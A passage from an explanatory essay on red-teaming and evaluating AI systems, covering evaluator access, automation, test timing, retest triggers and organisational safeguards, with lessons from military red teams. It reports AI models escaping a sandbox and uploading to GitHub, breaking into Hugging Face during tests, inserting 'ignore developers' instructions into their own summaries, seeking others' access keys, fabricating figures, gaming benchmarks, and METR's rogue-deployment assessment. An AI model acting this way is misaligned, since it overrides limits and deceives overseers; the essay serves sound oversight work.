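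Companies have reasons to limit access. Testers who can retrain a model or study its filters could leak details that help attackers or competitors, and the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal parts of its design. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking filters on, as part of stricter security for more capable models. Charnock and colleagues think that on-site work, temporary accounts and controlled connections can probably manage these risks, as similar measures do in other industries. They wrote in January 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, so their view may need revisiting for tests of models with strong hacking skills. At that time, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

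### Authority to obtain answers

Testers often need facts they can't get by prompting a system. The furniture shop's red team may ask an engineer which databases the chatbot can read and get no reply before the launch. A bigger budget doesn't help if nobody has the authority to make the engineer answer.

METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic: the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of its staff and background information on earlier models. METR also ran a few tests of its own. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. This was a sensible use of 10 business days, since Anthropic already had far more results than METR could have produced in that time. But an evaluator in this position has to trust that the company has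 not left out an awkward result, unless it can ask for the original records. METR also said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds.

The taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues distinguishes several levels of answer a company can give about its internal tests. At the lowest level, the company only makes an assertion. OpenAI, for instance, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A fuller answer includes the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest includes complete reports and conversations from internal red teaming. An outsider would need the fullest answer to notice that the company's testers had missed an obvious approach or misread a reply.

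Missing even a small fact about the set-up can make a test's results misleading. Gray Swan discovered that it had mislabelled some results in Anthropic's earlier system cards. It had meant to run newer Claude models without "thinking", the extra reasoning a model does before it answers, but a change in the default settings had switched thinking on. Such errors can happen without anyone hiding anything, and testers with a clear right to see the exact settings would be more likely to catch them.

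### Automation and the cost of delay

OpenAI responded to the complaints of 2025 by saying that automation allows good testing in less time, which is partly right. Automation most clearly relieves the shortage of attempts. Gray Swan's attacker could make 8,000 attempts against each model and repeat them with different safeguards, which few human teams could do. Large numbers of human attempts can also be cheap. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt, excluding the organisers' staff and computing costs.

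Automating the tests removes only part of the calendar time an evaluation takes. UK AISI's quickest tests ran in a few days, but checking and reporting brought the total to as much as two weeks, so even instant tests would have left much of the work to do. AI tools may since have shortened the checking and reporting, but somebody still has to decide what would count as a failure and whether a surprising result is real.

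Automation can only partly relieve the shortage of skilled people. Software can take over repetitive attacks and sort the outputs, which should spare people some of the worst material. The jump from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent shows how effective an automated attacker can become. But Gray Swan builds human insights into its attacker and trains it on techniques from its public competitions, so the software still depends partly on human inventiveness. UK AISI likewise used human experts' scores to calibrate its automatic graders, and advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

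Automation does almost nothing to fix shortages of access and authority. A program that sends requests through a public chat window meets the same filters as a person. If the filters send most of those requests to an older model, most of the results will be about the wrong system, however quickly the program collects them. Automating attacks also doesn't give testers the authority to make a company hand over its internal test reports.

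Developers can also reply that delay has drawbacks. Customers wait longer for useful features, and staff who supervise outside testers can't do other work. Delay may also leave people with a less safe product. With Anthropic's extra safeguards on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 34.09 per cent of attempts against Fable 5 and 12.80 per cent against Fable 5.1. Holding back Fable 5.1 for another month would have kept its future users on the more vulnerable model.

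This argument works only if the new model is safer overall, which a company can't know without testing it. Fable 5.1 was better than Fable 5 at resisting hidden instructions. But without Anthropic's usual instructions to the chatbot, it gave a harmless response to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests, down from 96.94 per cent for Fable 5. It was also Anthropic's strongest model yet at hacking, so a failure of its safeguards could be more serious.

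How long a launch should be delayed depends on what the testers would do with the time. If they have already made 3,000 independent attempts, another 3,000 would raise their chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 failure from 95 to 99.8 per cent. For a 1-in-100,000 failure, the chance would rise only from about 3 to 6 per cent. In either case, repeating the same kind of test is a weak reason to delay a launch. The testers could learn much more in a week if a new expert joined them or the developer switched off the filters for them. A mandatory waiting period would achieve little if the testers spent it repeating failed attacks.

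## Treating testing as a single event

Even a well-funded test is nearly always done at a single point in time, and its result holds for one version of a system in one set-up. Organisations go wrong when they keep relying on that result after the system, its users or its attackers have changed.

Testing only once and testing only late are different faults, though people often confuse them. Suppose the furniture shop tests its chatbot in March, while engineers can still redesign it, and launches in June. By Christmas the chatbot will have changed and the March result will no longer describe it, so the shop needs to test again. A bank might instead test its chatbot every December, a month after releasing the year's new features. It tests regularly, but customers use the new features for a month before testers attack them, so the bank needs to test before the release.

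Majumdar and colleagues are mainly worried that red teaming starts too late. They argue that testing something a company has already built misses the original purpose of red teaming, which was to challenge a plan. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and give the red team work at each. At the design stage, the shop's red team could have asked why the chatbot needed addresses before a customer logged in, and the engineers could have changed the design before building it. CSET puts more weight on repetition, because an organisation can track changes over time only if it tests regularly.

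### What makes a result expire

If a stranger got a private address out of a chatbot in March, that finding remains true of the March version. A clean result from March becomes less reliable over time, because people use it to infer that today's version is safe, and the chatbot may have changed since the test.

New weights undermine this inference. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's weights. A shop that rents its model from a supplier may get new weights without asking for them. The system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, can change far more often because an edit takes minutes.

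Adding tools or memory to a system can bring back failures that were already fixed. The shop fixed its leak by blocking access to addresses until a customer logged in. If engineers later add a tool that looks up past orders, and each order record includes a delivery address, the leak returns even though the original fix is unchanged.

A test result can also become outdated even if the software doesn't change. If the shop starts selling in Poland, its 500 English prompts are poor evidence of how the chatbot will answer people who write in Polish. And a chatbot that resisted every trick known in March may be fooled by one published in October.

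CSET adds that results can differ because the red team has changed. A worse score from new testers doesn't prove that the chatbot has got worse. To find out, the shop has to rerun its old prompts unchanged, along with any new prompts the testers write.

Small risks add up over many changes. Suppose each change to the chatbot has a 5 per cent chance of reopening the address leak. The chance that the repair survives *n* changes is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 50 per cent at the 14th change and to about 36 per cent by the 20th.

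The 5 per cent is invented. The calculation also assumes that every change carries the same risk, that the changes are independent, and that nobody retests or happens to close the leak again. If half of all repairs were permanent and each change had a 10 per cent chance of reopening each of the others, the average risk from the first change would still be 5 per cent, but 56 per cent of repairs would survive 20 changes. If instead 19 of the changes were small edits with a 1 per cent risk each, and the other was a switch to a new model with a 50 per cent risk, the repair would have a 41 per cent chance of surviving. That is close to the original figure, but one retest after the switch would deal with most of the risk.

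Retesting shortens the time a leak stays open, though it doesn't stop the leak from reopening. Under the original assumptions, with changes at equal intervals, the leak would be open for about 39 per cent of the time over 20 changes. If the shop retested after every fifth change and immediately repaired any leak it found, that share would fall to just under 10 per cent.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on the social network X when they tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised later that week and published an explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it.

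xAI attributed the bad replies to an update to code upstream of the chatbot, not to the language model. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unintentionally added instructions that xAI had stopped using. Staff noticed the problem the next morning and switched the chatbot off on X that afternoon, after the update had been live for 16 hours.

They then experimented with the instructions and identified three that mattered. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others were to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. None of the three mentions Hitler or Jews, so someone who only read them might not have foreseen the result.

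The full text of the statement, reposted as *groks instructies*, also says that xAI usually ran red-teaming and other tests on the complete system before connecting a new version of the model to Grok's account. These included testing the system prompt against the range of people found on X. The statement mentions testing changes before release in general terms, but it links the red-teaming to a new model and mentions no test of the 7 July update.

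Two fairly easy checks could have caught the problem. xAI could have used software to compare the full text that the model received before and after the update, which would have shown lines that nobody meant to add. It could also have rerun its red-team prompts on the complete system, including in threads that already contained hateful posts. Testing the language model alone would have missed the fault. xAI did something similar afterwards, when it simulated the threads that had triggered the problem to confirm the repair. By then it knew which threads to use, so a test beforehand would have been less certain to succeed.

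xAI is the only inside source, and outsiders have questioned its account. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to another change, over the 4 July weekend, when xAI updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, and called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

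If the weekend's edit was the real cause, comparing the texts would not have helped, because xAI had added that line on purpose. Only a test of Grok's behaviour could have revealed the line's effect. Under either explanation, somebody changed Grok's instructions, and a company that retests only when it has a new model would have missed the problem.

xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025 someone got round its code review and changed Grok's prompt so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. According to VentureBeat, xAI then promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. These measures were aimed mainly at an employee who edits the prompt, whereas in July the extra instructions came in through other code.

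Willison recorded another fault that xAI reported in its new model, Grok 4, a few days after the July failure. When a user asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. No test before 8 July could have found this, because the meme didn't exist yet. A chatbot that reads the live web can fail a test it passed the week before, even if its developer has changed nothing.

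### Models in use before their release

Whether a test is late depends on the decision it is supposed to inform. A test one month before public release is early for customers, but it is late for decisions about internal use if the company's staff have already been using the model for weeks. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that such internal use before release is common. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement.

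METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a test timed to public release can miss dangers that arise earlier. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research. Theft is particularly hard to address by testing, because someone could still steal the weights after a company stops using a dangerous model. METR accepts that tests before public release are probably necessary, since they can prevent customers from misusing a model, but it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

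OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model that the company had trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that the company had restored limited access by 22 July that year, and that the model's persistence had given it more chances to take actions its users hadn't authorised. The monitored trial revealed failures that the tests had missed, but it also exposed OpenAI's own systems to the model.

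Testing earlier helps only if the test environment can contain the model, because a test can itself do damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies in tests of their own. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off and that Anthropic's models were running without the safety monitoring used on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, suggested that too little red teaming was "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, but he didn't name one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that after the break-in OpenAI tightened its test environments and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

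Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, as writing that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". That is persuasive for models that can hack their way out of a test. Public launch still matters most for the furniture shop, because its chatbot can only give strangers an address once they can use it.

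Companies differ in when they test. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. Another had completed outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness beforehand, but not all the others. Anthropic has since introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of its models as agents, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The UK's AI Security Institute needed more than a day for even its quickest automated tests, including checking. A 24-hour review may catch glaring problems before thousands of tasks depend on the model, but it leaves subtler ones to longer tests and monitoring.

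### METR's periodic assessments

METR has tried scheduling assessments by the calendar instead of by launch dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, regardless of what they were about to release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI.

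METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

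METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, calls periodic assessment of a company "much more promising" for judging misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. METR benefits if its own method succeeds, but there is a good argument for the method. A company-wide assessment includes models that are never released, and managers have no reason to shorten it when the launch schedule is crowded.

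Periodic testing also leaves gaps between exercises. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, after the first exercise had ended and before the second, which METR says ran from August to October. Reports can also be out of date by the time they are published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but METR published it 16 weeks later, on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. At that pace, 16 weeks bring as much progress as 32 weeks did a year earlier, which makes such a late warning much less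 useful.

Long delays aren't inevitable. On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research that month. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In the exercise that began in February, any company could withdraw without the public being told, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. A regular timetable can't guarantee that companies will take part or let the public see the evidence.

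### Arguments for and against continuous testing

Continuous testing is meant to catch problems that arise between scheduled tests. Cybersecurity teams already use continuous automated red teaming, in which software constantly probes an organisation's defences. The approach is most useful for changes that nobody recognises as important. xAI had no reason to call in a red team for a routine code update, but software could have rerun the tests automatically. Continuous checks can also reveal drift, a gradual decline in a model's performance as the world changes after its training.

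Automatic tests can go beyond a fixed list of questions. In June 2026 OpenAI announced Deployment Simulation, which recreates real usage before a model's release. According to Digital Today, it uses older models to predict how newer ones will behave, such as GPT-5 to simulate GPT-5.1.

Cost is a serious objection to repeating full human exercises. Ofcom's hypothetical exercise took 143 person-days, so repeating it after each of 20 changes would take 2,860 person-days, or about 13 years for one person. Automated tests of advanced skills can be expensive too. Axios reports that harder benchmarks need ever more computing power, and that one unpublished software flaw for a realistic hacking test can cost $50,000 to $100,000. But rerunning 500 saved prompts on a shop's chatbot costs very little.

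Tests can also become a routine that people ignore. Majumdar and colleagues warn that monitoring systems often raise false alarms, which tire staff and may hide real incidents. If software runs the shop's 500 prompts every night and wrongly flags one reply in 1,000, engineers will get a false alarm about every two nights. After dismissing forty false alarms, they may also dismiss a real leak.

A more fundamental problem is that developers can tune a system to pass the tests they know. The shop's engineers could block all 500 prompts by their wording and get a perfect score, but the chatbot would still leak to anyone who phrased the trick differently. Much larger models may have the same problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

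Tuning a model to tests may do less harm, however, when the tests resemble real use. OpenAI found that when it improved its long-running model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in deployment, though this is a company's report on its own method. The shop could also withhold some prompts from the engineers and compare the chatbot's scores on the known and withheld prompts. If it passes all the known prompts but fails many of the others, the engineers have tuned it to the test without fixing the leak.

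Companies that sell "continuous" tools have a reason to present frequent testing as thorough testing. A tool that sends the same 500 prompts every hour produces 12,000 results a day, but those results still cover only 500 prompts. Commercial ties are common in this field. Majumdar, for instance, is affiliated with the company Vijil, although the paper gives automation a minor role and treats red teaming mainly as critical thinking by people. Before buying such a tool, the shop should ask how often the attacks change, whether they reach the complete chatbot, including its databases, and who has to act on an alarm.

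### Which changes need human testers

Automatic reruns are good at showing whether an old failure has come back but poor at finding one that nobody has thought of. The shop therefore needs people to test the chatbot when it gets new powers, new users or a new model.

| Change | Automatic rerun | Human exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small edit to the system prompt, or a fix to surrounding code | Yes, on the complete system | Only if the rerun shows unexpected behaviour |
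| New underlying model | Yes | Yes, covering all the main risks |
| New tool, such as issuing refunds, or memory of past chats | Yes | Yes, aimed at what the chatbot can now do or remember |
| New country or group of customers | Yes, with translated prompts | Yes, with testers who know the language and the customers |
| New attack method | Yes, once testers have adapted the attack to the chatbot | A short one, to find variations |
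| No known change for several months | Yes | Yes, at a fixed interval |

A small edit can have a large effect, as a few lines of instructions did in Grok's case. But having a human team test every edit would be wasteful, and testers who ran twenty trivial exercises a year would have little time for a new model. Rerunning earlier tests can show which edits change the chatbot's behaviour, so that people investigate only those.

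An urgent security repair may need a different order. If strangers are already collecting addresses, the shop should rerun its saved prompts, release the repair, and then have human testers attack it. Waiting two weeks for a full exercise would leave customers exposed to a leak the shop knows about.

### How late testing feeds reluctance

In the earlier cost model, a late repair cost so much that the company was better off not testing. A team that always tests late therefore brings managers mostly findings that are expensive to fix. The managers come to associate red teaming with missed launches. Next time they may invite the testers even later, which makes repairs more expensive still, or give them a narrower task, which means they find fewer problems.

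The weather-prediction project in *Organization Matters* fits this pattern. But the interviews didn't follow one company through several projects, so they can't show that a late finding on one project made managers more reluctant on the next one.

Flaws found early are cheaper to fix, but early test results are more likely to be out of date by launch. The shop therefore needs to test the design early, then test the finished chatbot before launch. By then the engineers should have fixed the basic flaws, and the managers can set aside a few days to fix any that the changes have brought back.

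## Practices inside an organisation that keep testing effective

An organisation needs someone who can insist, even when the schedule is tight, on testing a design early and the finished system before launch. Armed forces have run red teams for decades, and they learned long before AI companies did how easily such teams lose their influence.

### Lessons from older red teams

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed the military's red teams, both those that play the enemy and those that play devil's advocate. Its report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), calls their record "mixed at best".

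The task force listed typical reasons red teams fail. Some don't take the assignment seriously, and members of the task force recalled rarely receiving a clear objective when they served on red teams. Some lose their independence, which can happen even without pressure if the team starts guessing what its sponsor wants. Others work so far from the decision-makers that nobody listens, or talk so little with the blue team that they become "just another sideline critic". A team can also lose managers' trust by leaking its findings, or have too little money to challenge the blue team properly.

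Even a skilled red team can have little effect. From the early 1990s, the US missile defence agency had small groups of young officers and civilians try to defeat American missile defences. They had recent engineering degrees and used commercial software and standard machine tools, without access to classified information. Over more than a dozen missions they designed countermeasures and often built them, and several worked in flight tests. But a task force could not tell whether the work had much effect on the missile defence programme.

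The US Navy's programme for protecting its ballistic-missile submarines did better and had run for about 30 years by 2003. It had stable funding, highly competent staff, detailed access to the submarine programme and the freedom to criticise it. It also answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections. The task force thought these conditions largely explained why it had stayed effective. This is only one case, though, and the Navy had an unusually strong reason to listen because the submarines carried nuclear weapons.

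Micah Zenko, a foreign-policy researcher, reached similar conclusions from 17 case studies in *Red Team* (2015). King's review of *Red Team* lists Zenko's six principles. The boss must support the red team. Its members need an outsider's objectivity and an insider's knowledge. They should be fearless sceptics with some tact, and should vary their methods. The organisation must be willing to hear bad news and act on it, and it should use red teams as much as it needs to but no more. King thinks the boss's support probably matters most. Without it, Zenko said in an interview for The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*, the team won't get the funding, time or reach it needs.

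Zenko opened the chapter on these principles with a warning from Gregory Fontenot, a retired colonel who ran the US Army's school for red teamers: "When you hear 'best practices,' run for your lives" (reproduced by the Council on Foreign Relations). The Defense Science Board had a related doubt, expecting a change of culture to do far more for red teaming than attempts to institutionalise it or put someone in charge.

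No rule will make testing effective in a company whose leaders don't want it. But leaders can write a rule faster than they can change a culture, and a rule gives a junior tester something to cite. *Organization Matters* uses two terms from organisational research that help to show when a rule has become ineffective. In "policy-practice decoupling", a company adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In "means-ends decoupling", it carries out the policy, but the work no longer serves its purpose. An auditor can detect the first by checking whether the tests took place, but has to look at what changed afterwards to detect the second.

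### A reporting line outside the product team

Testers who work inside a product team know the design and hear about changes early, but their pay and promotion depend on people whose launch they might delay. Testers in a separate department can be more frank, but they may test an outdated version or report their findings too late to influence decisions.

The missile defence agency tried both arrangements. Some of its red teams had little contact with the blue team and described countermeasures that an enemy might invent. Their work tended to have little effect on the programme. Other red teams looked for weaknesses in the defence system, which required them to constantly exchange detailed information with its builders. The task force thought this exchange had been hard to achieve and sustain, despite good intentions. The agency's director responded by concentrating on a few critical issues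 and setting up a "white team" to get the two sides talking.

A company can ease the tension by having testers work alongside the product team without reporting to it. They attend design meetings and read the code, but somebody outside the team sets their pay, receives their reports and can order repairs, as in the Navy's programme. This makes testers less afraid of finding problems, because they no longer depend on the people they criticise. It also makes findings harder to suppress, because a product manager can't soften a report that has already gone to someone else.

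This arrangement would not have helped the Chinese tester whose own boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, unless the senior official had heard from testers directly. It also does little if the official earns a bonus for launching on time or reads only summaries that the product manager has approved. Testers who expect to return to the product team next year may go easy on that team now.

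### Power to delay a release

Suppose the furniture shop's testers report an address leak on Wednesday, two days before launch. If they can only advise, the launch goes ahead unless they can meet a busy managing director and persuade him or her to stop it. The product manager has to get that meeting instead if a serious finding stops the launch unless the managing director overrules it in writing.

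An absolute veto would give testers more power, but delays do them little harm, so they might block too much. Product managers would also have a reason to keep doubtful projects away from them. If a named executive can overrule the veto, the final decision rests with someone who has to weigh both sides, and there is a record of who made it.

Most of the public evidence of such power being used concerns chief executives and safety chiefs, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next Claude model. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January so that the company could improve security and alignment. Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied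 with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Anthropic delayed when waiting was relatively easy, before it had spent computing power on the model or promised it to customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The delay is good evidence that the leaders of one company were willing to do so, but weaker evidence about whether a tester lower down could have stopped a launch that Amodei wanted.

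A product manager can also get round testers' power to delay a release by offering customers a "preview" or a "pilot" instead. The rule that gives testers this power therefore needs to define a release as letting anyone outside the test team use the system.

### Criteria written before testing

When a launch date is close, being "satisfied" with progress can mean almost anything unless the organisation has set pass and fail criteria in advance. These criteria state which version the team will test, how many attempts it will make, which replies count as failures, who judges the unclear ones and what happens after a failure. Their main benefit is that managers find it harder to play down a bad finding, such as a leak, when they have already agreed that it would stop the launch.

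A test plan should also name who may change the rules during a test and require them to record why, because people don't always keep to a plan they have agreed. The US military described its 2002 war game, Millennium Challenge, as an experiment in which the opposing force would have some free play. The commander of that force later raised concerns, and the Defense Science Board concluded that the game had been more a demonstration than an experiment, because events were orchestrated in a way that made free play impossible.

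Even a good criterion can become ineffective if managers can repeat the test until the chatbot passes. Suppose the shop will launch if 200 independent attempts produce no address. If the chatbot leaks an address once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 37 per cent chance of passing. If the managers can run the test up to three times and keep the best result, the chance rises to 75 per cent, although nobody has repaired anything. After a failed test, the team should repair the chatbot before testing it again.

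Criteria cover only failures that somebody foresaw, so GPT-4o's uneasy testers had no criterion to cite. A rule could give any two testers who share a worry three extra days to look into it. Sometimes a criterion is wrong. If the shop's software counts invented addresses as leaks, the team should correct the definition, note the change and rerun the whole test.

### A protected budget

When a project overruns, managers look for savings in the remaining work, which often includes testing. One remedy for under-resourcing is a protected testing budget that the product manager can't cut. It should cover engineers' time for repairs as well as testers' time. The US Air Force's red team had its own funding and the authority to design and run field tests, so it didn't need to ask for money from the projects it assessed.

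A fixed testing budget gives each product less testing time as the company adds products. Four testers who each work 220 days a year have 880 days in total, which allows 176 days per product for five products but only 88 for ten. A company can also spend a protected budget entirely on easy tests that its systems are likely to pass.

*Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* (Zenko, 2025) argues that the most useful exercises are "early and rare", and that leaders should save them for novel, complex and consequential choices. Zenko now does red teaming at a consultancy and mainly has strategic decisions such as mergers in mind. The advice suits exercises run by people on AI systems fairly well, since skilled people are scarce, but it is a poor reason to skip automatic reruns that cost a few pounds. The Defense Science Board disagreed slightly about starting early. It thought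 organisations usually called in red teams too late, but warned that heavy-handed criticism at the start could kill promising ideas.

### Owners, deadlines and accepted risks

Giving each finding a named owner and a deadline directly remedies the kind of neglect found at the FAA, which didn't track repairs. The owner must have the power to make the repair, or at least to demand it. The deadline should depend on the finding's severity, and missing it should automatically trigger a consequence, such as switching off the affected feature.

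Assigning owners and deadlines to findings can become a formality. Making one engineer the owner of 60 findings meets the requirement on paper but changes nothing. Engineers can avoid missing a deadline by downgrading a finding from serious to minor, which gives them another month. Whoever reported the finding should therefore see any downgrade and be able to object.

In September 2026 OpenAI set deadlines for disclosing incidents to the public, which is a separate task from fixing them, and announced six new cases of misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had put instructions to ignore developers' messages into its own summaries, and that OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones.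 The earliest of the six incidents dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the disclosure.

Under the new process, any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI then places the case on one of three tracks.

| Track | Stated deadline for public reporting |
| --- | --- |
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
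| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and disclosure obligations can delay the details. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose a case, the employee can take it to senior leadership.

This is a sensible defence against suppression, because a case can enter the process without a manager's approval. But OpenAI could meet every deadline and still leave the underlying behaviour unfixed. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which harmed another company, would probably go on the track with no fixed deadline. Escalation also ends with the company's own leaders, who may be the ones reluctant to publish. OpenAI could make the process easier to judge by publishing how many cases employees flag, how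 many go on each track and how many days pass between the flag and the disclosure.

Some findings will stay unfixed for good reasons. A written acceptance of the risk should name the executive who accepted it, quote the original finding, give the reasons and set an expiry date. Without one, a decision that was reasonable for a trial with 50 customers can still be in force when there are 50,000.

Executives who sign risk acceptances one at a time can lose sight of the total risk. If each of 30 accepted risks has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing an incident within a year, there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one. Reviewing the whole list every few months helps executives notice this.

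### Retest triggers

A retest trigger is a change or event, fixed in advance, after which a team must repeat its tests. It prevents people from treating an old result as current. Triggers work best when software can detect them. If the rule is to retest "after any significant change", the team has to argue about what is significant, usually with someone who wants to release soon. A rule to retest "whenever the text that the model receives is different from the text we tested" leaves little room for dispute, and would have required a retest after the update that changed Grok's instructions in July 2025.

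Some triggers for retesting have to describe what a system can do. During internal use, OpenAI found that its long-running model had spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. The model found one and uploaded its work to the code-hosting site GitHub. Earlier models had given up, so the important change was persistence. A trigger list limited to new tools and new customers would have missed that change, and so would a test that stopped after half an hour.

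Teams can avoid triggering a new test by splitting a large change into small ones that each fall below the threshold. A fixed maximum interval between full tests limits how long those changes can go without one.

### A fixed testing period before internal use

Triggers determine when to test a system but don't guarantee that testing finishes before people start using it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 11 November 2026) proposes a legal minimum testing period. A developer would save a version of its model, called a checkpoint, and file a hash with an auditor, which is a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to surface.

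The rule would apply once a checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers could continue training during the wait. annawang decided against blocking training as well, partly because that would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

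The proposal leaves the penalty for wrongly claiming an exemption undecided, and it still needs a measure of "substantially more capable" that developers can't easily dispute. annawang also notes that the wait could end when a developer meets some condition instead of after a set time.

A mandatory waiting period can discourage repairs if it restarts whenever a model's weights change. Suppose testers find a flaw on day 8 of 10 and engineers retrain the model to remove it. The company could use the flawed model in two days but would have to wait another 10 to use the repaired one. Starting the wait from any "sufficiently similar" checkpoint, another option annawang lists, would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide what counts as similar.

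The right length of testing is also uncertain. Ten calendar days contain six to eight business days. miclchen quotes AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard under which substantially novel systems often need at least 20 business days. This agrees with the EU's code of practice.

Anthropic has adopted a narrower version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The commitment does not restrict other internal uses. Häggström (2026) quotes it in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers 14 days absurdly short. Even if six more generations of Claude came between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities, the waits would total only 84 days.

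Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate how much such waits would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The estimated delay is 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This is disappointing for people who want a long slowdown, but it suggests that allowing time for testing would slow developers fairly little.

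A mandatory wait that applied only before public release would not affect internal use, and *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such a delay unless developers also delay development and internal deployment. If the wait applied before internal use, a developer could still file the hash and test nothing. The law would have to require a record of the tests as well as the wait.

### Why counting findings misleads

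Research on hospitals shows why managers can badly misjudge a red-team programme if they go by the number of its findings.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson expected better-led hospital units to make fewer mistakes with drugs. The study covered eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days. Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about leadership and teamwork, and 159 replied.

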